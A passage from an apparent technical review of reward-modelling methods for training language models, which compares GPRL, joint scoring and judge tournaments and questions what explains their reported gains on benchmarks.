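| GPRL, 2B GPM | 45.21% | 51.08% | 1,699 | – | – |
| GRPO, 8B Bradley-Terry | 40.51% | 41.92% | 1,893 | 7.69 | 35.41 |
| GPRL, 8B GPM | 48.33% | 56.51% | 1,600 | 8.33 | 37.98 |

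GPRL improved both win rates while making answers shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain its lead. Length still affects the size of that lead. With the 8B models, GPRL is 7.8 points ahead on the raw rate and 14.6 ahead on the length-controlled one, so nearly half of the larger figure comes from the correction for its shorter answers. (Both papers give lengths in tokens, but the figures are probably characters, AlpacaEval's usual unit. GPRL's answers average 1,600, although training capped them at 512 tokens.)

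The table also compares both methods at the third epoch, although Umer and colleagues report that the baseline, GRPO with the Bradley-Terry model, peaked before then and declined. The baseline's MT-Bench score of 7.69 is below the 8.03 that the GPM experiments recorded for the untrained policy. A developer who tested the policy regularly would have kept an earlier version, which would have narrowed the gap. But GPRL stayed within about half a point of its peak through five epochs, and not having to stop training at the right moment is a practical advantage.

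Tests of GPRL's individual parts help to show where the gain comes from. These are length-controlled win rates with the 8B models:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 41.9% |
| GPRL with one pair of numbers | 44.2% |
| Three pairs, normalised together | about 52.5% |
| Three pairs, without reweighting | 52.8% |
| Full GPRL, three pairs | 56.5% |

One pair is enough for GPM to represent a simple cycle, though Umer and colleagues treat the version with one pair as equivalent to a Bradley-Terry reward. This version beat Bradley-Terry by only 2.3 points, a difference that chance could explain with 805 prompts.

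The other 12.3 points came from using three pairs. Separate normalisation added about 4 points and reweighting 3.7, and neither has any effect with only one pair. If those effects add up, the extra numbers account for the remaining 4.6 points or so. Better predictions probably don't explain that remainder, because using three pairs instead of one raised the Llama-based GPM's RewardBench average by only half a point. How training combines the dimensions seems to matter more than the cycles they can represent.

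Developers could also train separate Bradley-Terry models for accuracy, safety and style, normalise each model's scores separately and apply the same reweighting as GPRL. If the resulting policy performed as well as GPRL's, the gain wouldn't depend on GPM's account of preferences.

The results by category also suggest that cyclic preferences don't explain the gains. GPRL's largest MT-Bench gain over the best SPPO or GPO policy was one point in coding, though this result rests on only 10 conversations. Its WildBench score for mathematics and data was 2.84 points above the GRPO baseline's. Many answers in these categories are simply right or wrong. On Arena-Hard v2, a set of 500 difficult prompts, GPRL scored 1.3% and the baseline 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts.

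### Joint scoring and an unstable baseline

Yang, Ma and colleagues tested joint scoring by training Molmo2-4B, a model that answers questions about images and videos. They trained it with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four responses to each. GPT-4 judged the policies on three benchmarks: WildVision, which compares answers to users' questions about images; LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers; and MMHal, which scores answers from 0 to 6 and penalises invented details.

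| Policy | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Trained with separate scores | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Trained with joint scores | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |

Joint scoring did best on all three, although separate scoring gave most of the improvement on MMHal. Yang, Ma and colleagues also report that the policy trained with joint scores kept its performance on 24 standard benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers.

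The main text describes the two policies as having the same setup, but the appendix lists different training settings. The table shows the joint run and all four runs with separate scores. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Scoring | Parameters trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Full language model | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
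| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Only exclamation marks |
| Separate | Full language model | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Separate | Full language model | 0.000001 | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4% |

None of the runs with separate scores used the same settings as the joint run. The two that failed had a KL penalty less than half as strong, so the weaker penalty may have caused part of the instability. The instability may also reflect a weakness in the reward model that scores responses separately, since the fourth run had a much stronger penalty and still ended slightly below the untrained policy on WildVision. Training with both kinds of reward under the same settings would separate these explanations.

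Yang, Ma and colleagues attribute the better result to the comparative signal that joint scoring provides. But GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so separate scores also become comparisons before they affect the policy. A simpler explanation is that the joint reward model was more accurate. The Molmo2 model that scored responses separately did worse on reward benchmarks than Molmo2 without reward training, and a policy can easily exploit a weak reward model. With Qwen3-VL, where the gap in accuracy was only 2.1 points, the benefit to a policy might be much smaller.

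The reward model's output layer is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. Replacing the joint model's two-layer scoring network with a single linear layer lowered its average accuracy from 64.8% to 64.0%, which is still far above the separate model's 54.0%.

### Tournaments against other ways of using a judge

Yang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports and tested it on Deep Research Bench. All their methods used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and differed in how they turned its judgements into rewards. The table shows overall scores after one and two epochs. The tournament averages are calculated from the paper's ten settings.

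| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One score for each report | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| A score for each criterion, added up | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| A score for each criterion, normalised separately | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.15 | 51.81 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The untrained policy scored 32.13, so scoring each report separately had no lasting benefit. The paper's cost comparison lists 38.98 for separate scoring, but this is the average of five methods' first-epoch results, including two that do worse than any in the table. The best separate method reached 42.79, and against that score the advantage of comparing all pairs falls from 7.3 points to 3.5.

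After the second epoch, even that advantage had disappeared. Scoring each report alone worked as well as comparing every pair, provided training normalised each criterion separately. This method, called GDPO, resembles GPRL's treatment of GPM's dimensions, but it uses ordinary scores, which can't represent a cycle of preferences. It scored 9.5 points higher than adding up the criteria, which supports the idea that separate normalisation is responsible for part of GPRL's success.

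The tournaments' lead is also smaller than the 4.52 points over the strongest baseline that Yang, Chen and colleagues report. That figure is for their best setting against the all-pairs method, but GDPO scored slightly higher than all pairs, which makes the lead 4.38 points. More importantly, they chose the best of ten settings using the same benchmark that measured the improvement. The average tournament was only 1.1 points ahead of GDPO.

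Each result comes from a single training run, and the results don't show that any setting is reliably better. The setting that scored highest after two epochs (eight tournaments in groups of four) had scored lowest after one. The ten scores after two epochs have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the best of ten random draws with that spread would typically be 4 to 5 points above their average. The top setting scored 3.3 points above the average, so luck could explain its lead over the others.

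None of these baselines is a trained Bradley-Terry reward model. The study compares ways of using a judge, so developers can't use its results to decide whether to replace a reward model with tournaments.

### Could cycles or context effects explain the gains?

The experiment with favourite colours is the clearest case in which a richer account of preferences changed a policy, but it used invented preferences and one-word answers. The larger studies didn't first establish that the preferences in their training data formed cycles, so they can't show that representing cycles was useful.

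GPO and GPRL also discard much of the information in a cycle, because they average each response's scores against the group before updating the policy. Representing cycles could still matter over several rounds, but none of the experiments isolates that effect.

The extra parameters in GPM's larger output layer are a weak explanation for its results. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, giving each response six numbers instead of one adds about 20,000 parameters to 8 billion. But the extra numbers also change the information available to the training method, and GPRL's results suggest that this can be valuable even if no preferences are cyclic.

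For joint scoring and groupwise judges, the main alternative explanation is that seeing other responses makes it easier to notice mistakes, though it doesn't always. Yang, Ma and colleagues asked 13 models to find the best of four responses, either by comparing all six pairs or by reading all four at once. The table shows accuracy for some of these models on questions about images.

| Judge | Comparing pairs | Reading all four |
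|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% |

Across all 13 models, reading the four responses together lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points on images and 0.5 points on videos. R1-Reward's large drop may be due to its training, since it normally compares two responses at a time. A model seems to need suitable training to benefit from a larger group, and one model's gain from joint scoring may not carry over to another.

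Calibration could also explain the tournament results. A judge has to use its scale consistently from one report to the next when it scores them separately, but not when it only picks a winner. Comparing reports can therefore give GRPO a better ranking even when every report has a fixed quality and nobody's preferences depend on the alternatives. Normalising each criterion separately also corrects for differences in how the judge uses its scale, so the success of that method fits this explanation.

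### Would people prefer these policies?

The risk of circular evaluation is greatest in the tournament study, where the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, supplied the rewards and graded the final reports. If it overrates confident prose or long lists of sources, a policy can learn to supply them and score well without becoming more useful. Every method could exploit such biases, but one that follows the judge more closely will also learn them more thoroughly. The main results don't include the reports' lengths, so they can't rule out the most familiar bias, a preference for longer reports. Yang, Chen and colleagues report that tournaments remained effective with another base model and in tests with another judge, which makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain the entire result.

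In the joint-scoring study, a reward model trains the policies and GPT-4 judges them, but the two aren't fully independent. About 29% of the reward model's training examples come from two collections of AI feedback, RLAIF-V and VLFeedback. Another 7,198 comparisons, less than 2% of the data, come from WildVision, the source of the benchmark with the largest reported gain. Their inclusion doesn't mean that test questions leaked into training, but it does make WildVision a less independent test.

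Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their AlpacaEval results come from an automated judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with known length and style biases. Length control addresses only the length bias. A policy could still score higher by using a format or tone that the judge rates highly, and this would look like better alignment.

Researchers could test the central claim more directly with human raters. They would first collect enough judgements to identify prompts on which majority preferences form a cycle, and similar prompts on which they don't. They would then train one policy with a Bradley-Terry model and another with a model that can represent cycles, using the same data and training settings, and ask new raters to compare the answers. If the second policy's advantage comes from representing cycles, it should be larger on the cyclic prompts. An equal advantage on both kinds of prompt would suggest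 that it comes from some other difference between the models.

### How ordinary reward models compare today

On benchmarks with images and videos, reward models that score responses separately now trail the best judges. Yang, Ma and colleagues report these averages over six benchmarks, two of which they built themselves:

| Model | How it judges responses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Molmo2-4B | Scores them together | 71.2% |
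| GPT-5 | Compares pairs | 69.5% |
| R1-Reward, 7B | Compares pairs after written reasoning | 66.5% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, 7B | Scores them separately | 63.0% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | Scores them separately | 61.4% |

These models have different bases and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring. The gap was much smaller in the controlled comparison with Qwen3-VL.

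For text, the evidence against ordinary reward models is weaker still, since Skywork's Bradley-Terry model scored higher on RewardBench than the best GPM. But RewardBench is now an old test. Yang, Ma and colleagues describe its successor, RewardBench 2, as having harder human data and correlating better with how well reward models work in use. That correlation matters here because the policy trained with the less accurate of two Bradley-Terry models won more often.

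Developers can use different kinds of reward for different tasks. Umer and colleagues describe current practice as using automatic checks for mathematics and code, as in DeepSeek-R1, and preference-based methods for open-ended tasks. NVIDIA's training of Nemotron 3 Nano shows that a judge that compares responses can also work in a released model. NVIDIA compared responses in a ring but converted the results into one reward per response, so it could use a comparative judge without training on cyclic preferences.
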